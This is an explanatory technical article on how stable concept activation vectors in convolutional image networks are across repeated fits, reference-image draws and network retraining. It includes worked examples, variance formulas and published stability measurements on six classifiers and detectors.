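# How stable are concept vectors in convolutional networks under random initialisation and tiny input changes?

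## What is a concept vector, and what can make it vary?

A concept vector is a direction in the internal activations of a neural network that stands for something a person can name, such as "stripes", "green" or "pedestrian head". People use these vectors to find out whether a trained network carries information about a concept and whether its decisions depend on it. The vector is always an estimate made from a sample of images, with a fitting program, on one particular trained network, and changing any of these can change the vector.

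Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks, which are designed for image tasks such as classification and object detection. These networks pass an image through a sequence of layers. In each layer, a set of small filters slides over the input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Each grid is called a channel, and its numbers are called activations. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to object parts and whole objects. The network turns its last activations into one score per class (such as "zebra" or "cab"), and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training starts the filters at random values and adjusts them, over many passes through labelled images, until the scores match the labels.

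A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid produces 100,352 activations for a single image. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of the image in a space of 100,352 dimensions, called the layer's activation space. If striped images lie mostly towards one side of that space, an arrow pointing to that side can serve as the concept vector for "stripes".

### Building a vector for "stripes"

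The usual procedure comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It has four steps:

1. Collect concept examples (photographs of striped things) and reference examples (usually random photographs).
2. Run both sets through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations, that is, a flat boundary with the striped images on one side and the reference images on the other, as far as possible.
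4. Take the normal of that boundary, the vector at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side.

Kim and colleagues call the result a concept activation vector, or CAV. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the network does not have to be retrained. The number of images can be small. For one test, on the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The vector's meaning also depends on the reference examples. If pictures of dots and meshes replace the random photographs, the vector means "stripes rather than dots or meshes". The procedure always returns a vector, even if a few random photographs replace the striped ones, which is why Kim and colleagues added a significance test over repeated runs.

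Three ways of doing the third and fourth steps are in common use. Write $a_i$ for the activations of image $i$, and $y_i = +1$ for a concept example and $-1$ for a reference example. A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises only images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the last term keeps $w$ short. Logistic regression instead models the probability that an image shows the concept as $\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, normally with a similar penalty on length. In both cases $w$ is the concept vector. The third fit, difference of means, skips the search for a boundary:

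$$v=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{reference}} .$$

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original software defaults to the SVM, while logistic regression is the prominent option in the official code repository. It also cites a measurement in which difference of means ran 46.4 times faster on average. A recent variant, given in *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the mean of all images, concept and reference together, from the concept mean. A line of algebra shows that this changes the vector's length but not its direction.

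Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer, so their vector has one entry for every channel at every position. This full vector (3D) would have 100,352 entries in the layer above, and it depends on where the stripes appear in the picture. Averaging each channel over its grid first gives a pooled vector (1D) with 512 entries, which records how strongly each channel responds but not where it responds.

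Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, also uses one weight per channel but keeps the positions apart. It first turns each channel into a yes-or-no map, with a threshold $T_k$ that the channel exceeds only 0.5% of the time. At each image position it then computes

$$M=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k>T_k]\Bigr),$$

where $A_k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that position and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output is a mask that marks where in the image the concept is, and the weights $w_k$, learned by a form of logistic regression, are the concept vector. A second version works on spatial averages and only predicts whether the concept occurs anywhere. Fong and Vedaldi compared these combinations with the best single channel, mainly in AlexNet, an early image classifier, on a collection of over a thousand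 labelled concepts. Most concepts needed several channels. Even for colours, a combination did up to four times better than one channel. This is the main reason to speak of a concept *vector* and not of a "stripes filter".

### From a vector to a score

A classifier that separates striped from other images well shows that the layer encodes stripes. It does not show that the network uses them. Schnoor and colleagues keep these two questions apart, and the second needs another quantity, concept sensitivity. For an image $x$ and a class $k$, it is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the concept vector:

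$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v .$$

Here $a(x)$ is the image's activations at the chosen layer, $h_k$ is the rest of the network from that layer up to the score of class $k$, and $\nabla h_k$ is the gradient, which lists how much the score would change per unit change in each activation. A positive value means a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score for this image.

The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") turns these values into one number for the class. It is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

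$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of images in the class}} .$$

A score near 1 suggests that the concept pushes the network's predictions towards the class, a score near 0 suggests that it pushes them away, and a score of 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity, so an image with a barely positive sensitivity counts as much as one with a strongly positive sensitivity.

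Consider an invented example with two pooled channels. Two striped images have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two reference images have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the reference mean from the striped mean gives (4, 3), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the concept vector (0.8, 0.6). For a zebra image with gradient (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. If the striped images stay the same but two other reference images are drawn, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), the reference mean becomes (2, 0) and the concept vector becomes (0.6, 0.8).

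| Zebra image | Gradient | Sensitivity, first run | Sensitivity, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **1.00** |

The two vectors are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles), or an angle of about 16 degrees. This difference is still enough to move image C's value across zero and change the score by a quarter.

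### Three sources of variation

The colleague's result differs because of extraction variation. The network is the same, but the fitted vector changes with the draw of images or with random choices inside the fitting program. Wenkmann and Garreau describe how a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. An analyst would conclude from the first run that the concept favours the class, and from the second that it has no consistent influence.

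Retraining variation appears when the network itself changes. Two engineers may train the same design on the same images and differ only in the seed. The seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Both networks may classify zebras equally well, but nothing in ordinary training ties a pattern to a channel number. Stripes may drive channel 12 in one network and channel 340 in the other, so the two concept vectors could be nearly at right angles although both networks respond to stripes. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), a paper on networks that classify electrocardiograms, cites earlier work that lists starting weights among several sources of randomness critical to reproducible training. Comparing retrained networks also requires fitting a new vector on each, so the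 differences between them include some extraction variation.

The third source is an imperceptible perturbation, a random or deliberately chosen change to an image that is too small for a person to notice. Perturbing the concept examples moves the vector, while perturbing a zebra image under test can change the gradient, and therefore the concept sensitivity, without moving the vector. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the gradient of the class score with respect to a single pixel while moving in small steps from one image to a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a human. The gradient changed markedly, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. *SmoothGrad* measured the gradient at the pixels, whereas concept sensitivity uses the gradient at an inner layer, so the example makes it plausible that such perturbations also affect concept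 scores but does not show by how much.

### Two meanings of "initialisation"

The word "initialisation" makes the first two sources easy to confuse. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) warned that representations which vary strongly with "CA initialization weights" or with imperceptible changes of the input "must be identified and only very cautiously used". CA stands for concept analysis, and these weights are the starting values of the small concept classifier's $w$ in the formulas above, not the random values from which the network's own training began.

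Two pieces of evidence confirm that the random initialisation is that of the concept model, not the network. Mikriukov and colleagues define stability as obtaining similar representations "given the same CNN", the same concept definitions and the same probing images, and their experiments repeat the fitting on already trained networks. For this point they cite Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021). *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* reports that several runs for one concept yield different vectors, and aims to reduce the dependence on the choice and order of training examples and on "the initialization values", which are also those of the concept model, while the network stays unchanged.

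The warning and the measurements behind it therefore concern extraction variation. Testing a different random initialisation of the *network* means training it again, which takes far more compute, and low extraction variation does not imply low variation between retrained networks. For example, difference of means has no starting weights, so it returns the same vector on every run if the images and network are fixed, but it can return a quite different one after the network is retrained.

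### What an inspector stands to lose

The reliability of concept vectors matters in practice because they can be used to look for errors in medical models. Kim and colleagues applied them to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1 images, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This agreed with a known error, since the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less weight. Without a known error to compare it with, a score that was high only because of one draw of reference images could lead a team to correct a fault the network does not have, or to miss one that it does.

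The same problem affects safety evidence in driving. Mikriukov and colleagues, some of whom work at the car supplier Continental, point to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which recommends that people be able to inspect a system manually. An inspector might want to know whether a pedestrian detector depends on heads, torsos and legs. If the answer changes when the inspector repeats the analysis, it cannot support a safety claim. Schnoor and colleagues add that the problem is worst for borderline concepts, whose sensitivities are close to zero, and these are the cases where inspectors most need a reliable answer.

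A concept vector can be stable across runs and still point in the wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, planted known concepts in images: a timestamp on some melanoma photographs, extra brightness in some X-rays of children's hands, and defining body parts in synthetic birds. They could produce each image with and without the concept, which gave them a true direction to compare with. Across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard classifier, SVM vectors were better at separating images with the concept from those without it, but difference-of-means-type vectors lay closer to the true direction. This happens because information unrelated to the concept tilts the SVM vector. Suppose stripes raise channel 1 only, while general brightness raises channels 1 and 2 together. A classifier can then separate striped images better by subtracting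 some of channel 2, which cancels the brightness, but this gives its vector a negative weight on a channel that has nothing to do with stripes. The tilt comes from the structure of the data rather than chance, so repeating the run reproduces it.

A difference-of-means vector absorbs anything that distinguishes the two sets of images on average, not just the concept. If most of the striped examples show animals on grass and the reference examples do not, the vector will include grass. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), which covers more than 50 concepts and seven network designs, reports that Net2Vec-type vectors also frequently pick up the background along with the concept and can perform worse on road scenes. An inspector who relied on such a vector might never discover that a driving system performs badly when animals are on the road, even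 if repeated analyses gave the same result.

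## Why do repeated runs on one network give different vectors?

Repeated fits on an unchanged network can differ in the images drawn and in the fitting program's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order in which it reads the images. Rabold and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the resulting concept vectors differ. An SVM depends on outliers among the concept examples, many boundaries can fit equally well when a gap separates the two sets of images, and the optimiser (the routine that searches for the best weights) can itself give varying results. They did not separate these effects. Their 15 fits per layer came from three rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fit leaves out a different fifth of the images, so the sample and the optimiser's random choices varied together.

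### Outliers and gaps

If a flat boundary can separate the two sets and the penalty on length is weak, an SVM places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest images on both sides, and images further away have no influence. Suppose a layer has two pooled channels, with the reference images spread evenly along the line from (0, 1) to (0, 3) and 49 striped images spread evenly along the line from (4, 1) to (4, 3). The SVM vector is then (1, 0). If a fiftieth striped image has activations (1, 5), perhaps because its stripes are faint, the widest gap between the sets becomes slanted and the vector turns by 37 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6). The difference of means turns by less than 1 degree, because the outlier contributes only one fiftieth of the striped images' average.

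A run that includes this image will therefore give a very different vector from a run that misses it. An unusual reference image, such as a random photograph that happens to show stripes, can have the same effect. A stronger penalty on the vector's length reduces these differences by making the SVM's solution depend on more images.

Gaps between the sets are almost unavoidable when there are far fewer images than weights. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, a software library that implements the method, uses 120 images for each of three texture concepts. If an analyst adds 120 reference images and uses the full layer described earlier, the classifier has 100,352 weights but only 240 training images. Adding any vector $u$ at right angles to the activations of all 240 images to the weights $w$ leaves every output $w\cdot a_i+b$ unchanged, because $u\cdot a_i=0$. There are at least 100,112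 independent directions for $u$, and still at least 272 if the activations are pooled into a vector with 512 entries. The resulting classifiers all sort the 240 images identically and so have the same training accuracy, but they point in different directions and can give different concept sensitivities for a new zebra image.

### When the starting weights matter

The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ breaks this tie. A component of $w$ at right angles to all the images makes $w$ longer without improving the fit, so the best $w$ has no such component. The logistic regression loss is also convex, so it has no separate valleys, and the penalty makes it curve upwards in every direction of $w$, which leaves a single best vector. Two runs on the same images therefore return the same vector if both reach the minimum, whatever weights they started from.

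However, a run may stop before it reaches the minimum. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of the loss. The part of the gradient that comes from the data is a weighted sum of the training images' activations, so the component of $w$ at right angles to all of them changes only through the penalty, which shrinks it.

If a channel is zero on every training image, a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.01$ multiply its weight by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.998 at each step. A weight that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.41 after 100 steps and about 0.001 after 3,000. In a run that starts at −0.5, the weight is −0.41 after 100 steps. Without a penalty, both runs keep their starting values however long they continue. The channel may still affect the class score of the zebra images being tested, and if it does, the leftover weight affects their concept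 sensitivities.

Short fits are common. Rabold and colleagues made two passes through roughly 360 training images in batches of eight, or about 90 steps. They used the Adam optimiser, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.001, in each step. A typical weight therefore ended within about 0.09 of its starting value. They report quick convergence, but a loss can level off while weights that the data hardly constrain are still close to their starting values.

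Their loss is five times the Dice loss, which measures how far the predicted and labelled masks overlap, plus cross-entropy, the loss of logistic regression. The Dice loss is not convex, because it always lies between 0 and 1, and a convex function of unrestricted weights has no upper bound unless it is constant. A fit that uses the Dice loss can therefore have several local minima, which is a further reason that different starting weights can lead to different vectors, even if every run converges.

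### How the variance falls with more reference examples

For convex fits with a penalty, the draw of images is probably the main cause. Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) calculated how much the reference examples contribute. They keep $n$ concept examples fixed and draw $N$ reference examples at random from the training data. This matches common practice, where labelled concept images are scarce (about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection) and random photographs are plentiful. They measure variation by the total variance, which is the variance of each entry of the vector over repeated draws, summed over all entries.

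Difference of means shows the pattern in a few lines. Write $z_j$ for the activations of reference image $j$:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_j .$$

The concept mean is the same in every run and adds no variance. Let entry $k$ of the activations have variance $s_k^2$ across reference images. A sum of $N$ independent draws has variance $N s_k^2$, and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $s_k^2/N$. Adding up the entries gives

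$$\text{total variance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k s_k^2 .$$

This holds exactly for every $N$. Doubling the number of reference images halves the variance. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many images.

Logistic regression has no such simple formula, because each reference image acts on the weights through the whole fit. The main theorem of Wenkmann and Garreau shows that the same law emerges when $N$ is large:

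$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

Here $\beta_N$ is the vector fitted with $N$ reference examples, $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches, and $\Sigma$ is a fixed covariance matrix, which gives how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The error in $\beta_N$ follows a normal distribution with covariance close to $\Sigma/N$. Under one more technical condition, the total variance then falls as $1/N$. A similar theorem holds for the SVM's loss.

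The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The reference images surround the mean of the concept examples. In every direction from that mean, some fixed share of the reference distribution lies further out.
- The classifier's offset falls as $N$ grows, so that the predicted probability of the concept for a typical reference image shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.
- The fitted vector settles on a limit.
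- Very large activations are rare, which is true whenever activations are bounded.

Wenkmann and Garreau call the third of these central. The theorem assumes that the limit exists and describes the noise around it. They regard the surrounding condition as mild, but their illustration shows two dimensions of a network for tabular data, and the condition must hold in every direction. A concept whose mean lies to one side of all reference photographs would violate it, and such a concept is among the easiest to separate.

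They varied $N$ from 10 to 200 for images and from 10 to 300 for text and tabular data. At each value they fitted 10 vectors on separate draws, and they repeated this several times. The image tests used the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", mainly in ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. They also tested three other convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and models for text, tabular data, and images combined with text. The variance fell roughly as predicted, although more slowly in some settings. They fitted a curve $a/N+b$ to each set of results, where $b$ is a floor that adding reference images does not lower. The theory predicts $b=0$. The last three columns below are calculated from their fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50.

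| Fitting method | $a$ | $b$ | Variance at $N=10$ | Variance at $N=200$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 84% |
| SVM loss | 3.01 | 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 36% |

A pure $1/N$ law would give a 95% reduction. Difference of means almost reaches this, but the SVM falls far short. The theorem assumes that the program finds the exact optimum, whereas the default SVM program uses stochastic gradient descent, which reads the images in random order and stops after a limited number of passes. The optimiser could therefore cause the floor, as Rabold and colleagues' third reason would suggest, but no experiment on images separates its effect from other causes.

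Wenkmann and Garreau tested the optimiser and the starting weights on a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Variance fell with $N$ under Adam, its variant AdamW and stochastic gradient descent, though at somewhat different levels. Changing the seed for the starting weights barely changed the curves, and they conclude that the draw of reference examples is the main source of variance. This fits the argument that a penalised logistic regression has one optimum. But each curve shows the spread over reference draws for one seed, so overlapping curves show only that the seeds produce similar spreads. Measuring the effect of the starting weights directly would require keeping the reference examples fixed and changing only the seed. The result is also weak evidence about non-convex fits such as the one with the Dice loss.

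### From variance to cosine similarity

A total variance means little without the length of the vector, because an error of 0.5 matters more for a vector of length 1 than for one of length 10. Cosine similarity removes this dependence on scale. Let two runs return $v_1=m+e_1$ and $v_2=m+e_2$, where the mean vector $m$ has length 1 and the errors are independent, average zero and have total variance $t$. The expected dot product of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is 1, since every term that contains an error averages to zero. The expected squared length of each vector is $1+t$. Dividing the two gives

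$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{1}{1+t}.$$

The approximation is good when the noise spreads over many entries, because the lengths then hardly differ between runs.

With $t=1$, the noise is as large as the signal, and the expected cosine between the vectors from two runs is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. With $t=0.1$, it is 0.91, or about 25 degrees. Each vector is closer to the mean vector $m$ than to the other run's vector. Its cosine with $m$ is about $1/\sqrt{1+t}$, which gives 45 degrees for $t=1$ and 18 degrees for $t=0.1$.

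Where the $1/N$ law holds, reducing $t$ from 1 to 0.1 takes ten times as many reference images. An analyst can therefore estimate how many images are needed from two trial runs. If two runs with 50 reference images each give vectors with a cosine of 0.80, then $t$ is 1/0.80 − 1 = 0.25. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 requires $t=0.053$, or about 240 reference images. The forecast fails if the fitting method has a high floor, as the SVM did on ResNet-50.

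### What more reference images cannot settle

Keeping the concept examples fixed hides part of the variation. Another analyst would probably collect other pictures of stripes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, let both sets vary and treat the concept vector as a random vector whose distribution follows from the distributions of the images. For difference of means, its mean and covariance are

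$$\mathbb E[v]=\mu_{\text{concept}}-\mu_{\text{reference}},\qquad \text{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n}+\frac{\Sigma_{\text{reference}}}{N}.$$

Suppose the concept and reference sets are equally spread out and there are 50 concept examples. The total variance is then proportional to 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.040 with 50 reference examples, 0.022 with 500, and 0.020 with an unlimited number. Using ten times as many reference images therefore removes less than half of the variance. The 1/N law is correct for an analyst who reuses one folder of striped images, but it understates how much the vectors of two analysts would differ if each collected their own striped images.

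The formula also gives some guidance for other ways of fitting the vector. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by squared error with a penalty on length, gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the two sets are equal in size and the penalty is strong. They also derive how well a vector will separate new images, and show that the vector's covariance widens the spread of the classifier's outputs. Noise in the vector can therefore reduce accuracy on new images as well as agreement between runs.

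The expected vector contains $\mu_{\text{reference}}$, so it depends on the pool of reference images. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice "rather arbitrary" and argue that earlier work largely overlooked it. In the two-channel example from the previous section, the striped images had mean (5, 4) and the reference images had mean (1, 1), which gave the direction (4, 3). If a second analyst uses a pool of indoor photographs with mean (3, 0), her vector tends towards (2, 4), about 27 degrees from the first. As both analysts add images, their individual results become more repeatable, but the angle between their vectors settles at about 27 degrees. Neither analyst could detect this difference by repeating only their own runs.

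### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

Concept sensitivity is the product of a fixed gradient and the concept vector, so if the vector's variance falls as $1/N$, the sensitivity's variance does too. Yet Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off as $N$ grew. Their intuitive explanation, which they don't present as a theorem, is that some images in the class have sensitivities at or near zero, and a small change in the vector can flip their signs.

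Suppose a class has 100 images, of which 50 have clearly positive sensitivities, 30 have clearly negative ones and 20 are near zero. The TCAV score is 0.50 if all 20 borderline images come out negative and 0.70 if they all come out positive. All 20 sensitivities use the same concept vector, so an error in it can push many of them in the same direction, especially if the images have similar gradients. The score can therefore move outside the range of about 0.56 to 0.64, where it would usually stay if the signs were independent coin tosses. If only a linear step lies between the chosen layer and the class score, every image has the same gradient, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and a borderline concept can switch between the two from run to run.

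Whether the noise must persist depends on how near zero the sensitivities are. Let an image have sensitivity $s$ under the limiting vector. With $N$ reference images its sensitivity is approximately normal, with mean $s$ and variance $V/N$, where $V$ depends on the image's gradient and on $\Sigma$. The probability of the wrong sign is then

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s|\sqrt N}{\sqrt V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The table gives this probability for three images. For an image at exactly zero neither sign is wrong, so the entry is the probability of either sign.

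| Reference images $N$ | $s=0$ | $s=0.02\sqrt V$ | $s=0.1\sqrt V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 47% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 42% | 16% |
| 300 | 50% | 36% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 2% | practically 0 |

Only an image whose sensitivity is exactly zero under the limiting vector can stay noisy however many reference images are used. For the image at $0.02\sqrt V$, the variance of the sign hardly changes between 10 and 300 reference images, so an experiment over that range would show a plateau, but with 10,000 most of the noise is gone. An exact zero is also unlikely to matter much. If the image's gradient is zero, its sensitivity is zero under every vector, so it never counts as positive and adds no noise. Otherwise the gradient has to be exactly at right angles to the limiting vector, which would be a coincidence. In a finite class without such coincidences, the noise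 from reference sampling eventually disappears, although this may take an impractical number of reference images.

The measurements on ResNet-50 agree with this. With logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for the variance of the TCAV score fall between $N=10$ and $N=200$ by 71% in one layer and 88% in a deeper one. The floors of these curves correspond to typical deviations of only 0.04 and 0.02 in the score. The largest floors they report are for the census data with the SVM loss, where the typical deviation stays between 0.23 and 0.31. The variance of the concept vector also had a high floor in those runs, so variation in the vector may explain much of the noise in the score, even without borderline images.

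### How to spend a fixed number of reference images

An analyst with a fixed supply of reference images can use them all in one fit or divide them among several. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend large reference sets when the vector matters, and several independent runs with averaged scores when the TCAV score matters. If the variance of a single score does not depend on the reference set size $N$, the average over $s$ runs with separate reference sets has $1/s$ of that variance. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 rows of the census data into more and more subsets, and the variance of the average fell as expected. They warn that the best division depends on the method and the software.

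The case for many small runs is weaker if the plateau is not real. Suppose the variance of one score falls as $1/N$. Dividing $R$ images among $s$ runs gives each run $R/s$ images, which multiplies the variance of each score by $s$. Averaging the $s$ scores then divides the variance by $s$, so the average has the same variance as the score from a single run on all $R$ images.

Small runs can also shift the average score. Suppose the 20 borderline images in the class of 100 all have a slightly positive sensitivity of $0.1\sqrt V$, so that the score under the limiting vector is 0.70. With 10 reference images per run, each borderline image comes out positive only 62% of the time, and the average score tends to 0.62. With 300 per run, it tends to 0.69. Even if all 20 images flip together, splitting 2,000 reference images into 200 runs of 10 gives an average that typically varies by only 0.007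 between repetitions but is about 0.08 too low. The average of six runs of 300 varies more, by about 0.016, but is less than 0.01 too low.

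## How much do concept vectors vary between runs on one network?

Two fits of a pooled vector on the same network typically give directions 10 to 30 degrees apart, while two fits of a full vector can be more than 70 degrees apart. Mikriukov and colleagues (2023) found this by fitting every concept vector 15 times on each of six trained networks. Using a different collection of images can change the vector much more than repeating the fit does.

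### Fifteen fits on six networks

Three of the six networks (YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD) are object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. The other three (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0) are classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues used published versions of all six without further training. They examined ten layers in each detector and seven in each classifier.

The concepts for the classifiers were "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots", with images from the Broden collection. The concepts for the detectors were "head", "torso" and "legs", with synthetic images. A search program first grouped patches from photographs of people by the activation patterns they caused in YOLOv5s. The researchers looked through 30 groups, kept the three that matched body parts, and saved 100 patches from each. They made each image by pasting one to five patches onto a background of random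 noise.

Mikriukov and colleagues had 100 images of each concept and used 80 to fit the vector and 20 to test it. The reference examples were images of the other concepts. Besides full and pooled vectors, they fitted a third kind (2D), which averages over the channels and keeps one number per position.

### Separability times consistency

Their measure of stability has two factors. Separability uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images classified as striped that really are striped) and recall (the share of striped images that the classifier finds):

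$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the vectors for one concept and layer from $r$ runs. Separability is their mean F1 score on the test images, and consistency is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{separability}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}F_1(v_i),\qquad \text{consistency}=\frac{2}{r(r-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

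$$\text{stability}=\text{separability}\times\text{consistency}.$$

Fifteen runs give 105 pairs. The two factors have different baselines. Unrelated directions in a large activation space have a cosine near 0, but a useless classifier can have a fairly high F1 score. If the test set contains 20 images of each of three concepts, a classifier that labels every image "striped" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.5.

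### Pooled vectors agree much better than full ones

In the first YOLOv5s layer examined, the consistency was 0.977 for pooled vectors (an angle of about 12 degrees) and 0.346 for full vectors (about 70 degrees). By the formula in the previous section, a cosine of 0.346 means that the noise in a full vector has almost twice the variance needed to equal the signal ($t=1.9$). For the pooled vector, $t$ is about 0.02.

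Vectors that differed between runs could still classify images well. In layer 7 of the same network, full vectors had an F1 score of 0.941 but a consistency of only 0.664, which corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees. This can happen because many different boundaries can sort the same images. An analyst who checked only the F1 score would not notice the disagreement between runs.

For each kind of vector, the table gives the results for the layer where its product was highest. The two entries with two decimal places were calculated by dividing the published product by the other factor.

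| Network | Pooled: consistency | Pooled: F1 | Pooled: product | Full: consistency | Full: F1 | Full: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.955 | 0.96 | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.884 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.946 | 0.882 | 0.688 | 0.941 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.844 | 0.843 | 0.712 |
| ResNet50 | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.900 | 0.749 | 0.920 | 0.689 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.924 | 0.948 | 0.876 | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
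| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.898 | 0.986 | 0.885 | 0.843 | 0.968 | 0.816 |

Pooled vectors had the higher product in all six networks, mostly because they were more consistent. In ResNet50, though, full vectors had the highest F1 score in every layer.

Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that full vectors vary more because they have many more weights to fit from the same small number of images. The position of the concept in the images probably also contributes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, measured how much weight a full vector gives to each position of the grid. When the concept could appear anywhere in the images, the average over many runs gave all positions about the same weight, but they note that individual vectors could still favour some positions. For example, if the stripes in one sample lie mostly on the left, a full vector can encode that position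 as part of the concept, and the next sample may have stripes mostly on the right. Pooling removes information about position before the vector is fitted.

Concept vectors can be highly consistent between runs and still detect the concept poorly. In the last ResNet50 layer, the vectors with one number per position had a consistency of 0.976, higher than that of the pooled vectors. Their F1 score was 0.423, below the 0.5 that a classifier could get by always answering yes.

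### The effect of layer depth

For pooled vectors, greater depth mainly improved separability. In ResNet50, the F1 score rose from 0.668 in the first layer examined to 0.983 in the sixth, while consistency fell from 0.969 to 0.882. The product of the two was highest in layer 5. Mikriukov and colleagues had expected poor separation in early layers because their concepts were shapes and body parts, which networks usually represent in middle and late layers. Colour concepts might show a different pattern.

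Full vectors in the detectors also became more consistent with depth. In SSD, their consistency rose from 0.244 in the first layer to 0.844 in the last. This is probably because the grids become smaller towards the end of the network, so a full vector there has fewer entries and resembles a pooled one. In ResNet50, however, the consistency of full vectors was lower in the last layer (0.648) than in the first (0.726).

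The best layer also depended on the kind of vector. In YOLOv5s, it was layer 6 for pooled vectors and layer 8 for full ones. An analyst therefore cannot choose a layer by its relative depth alone, or assume that the best layer in one network will be best in another.

### How many concept examples are enough?

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20, 40 and 60 training images per concept. Stability improved with more images, but in most cases 80 were only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept in the discussion of their results, but in the conclusion they give 60 as the minimum for high stability in most cases.

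A rough calculation suggests that the right number of images depends on the kind of vector. The table shows the expected cosine if the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of images, as the 1/N law predicts when both sets grow together. It covers a vector that reaches 0.95 with 80 images, as a good pooled vector does, and one that reaches 0.60 with 80 images, as some full vectors do.

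| Images per concept | Expected cosine, pooled example | Expected cosine, full example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

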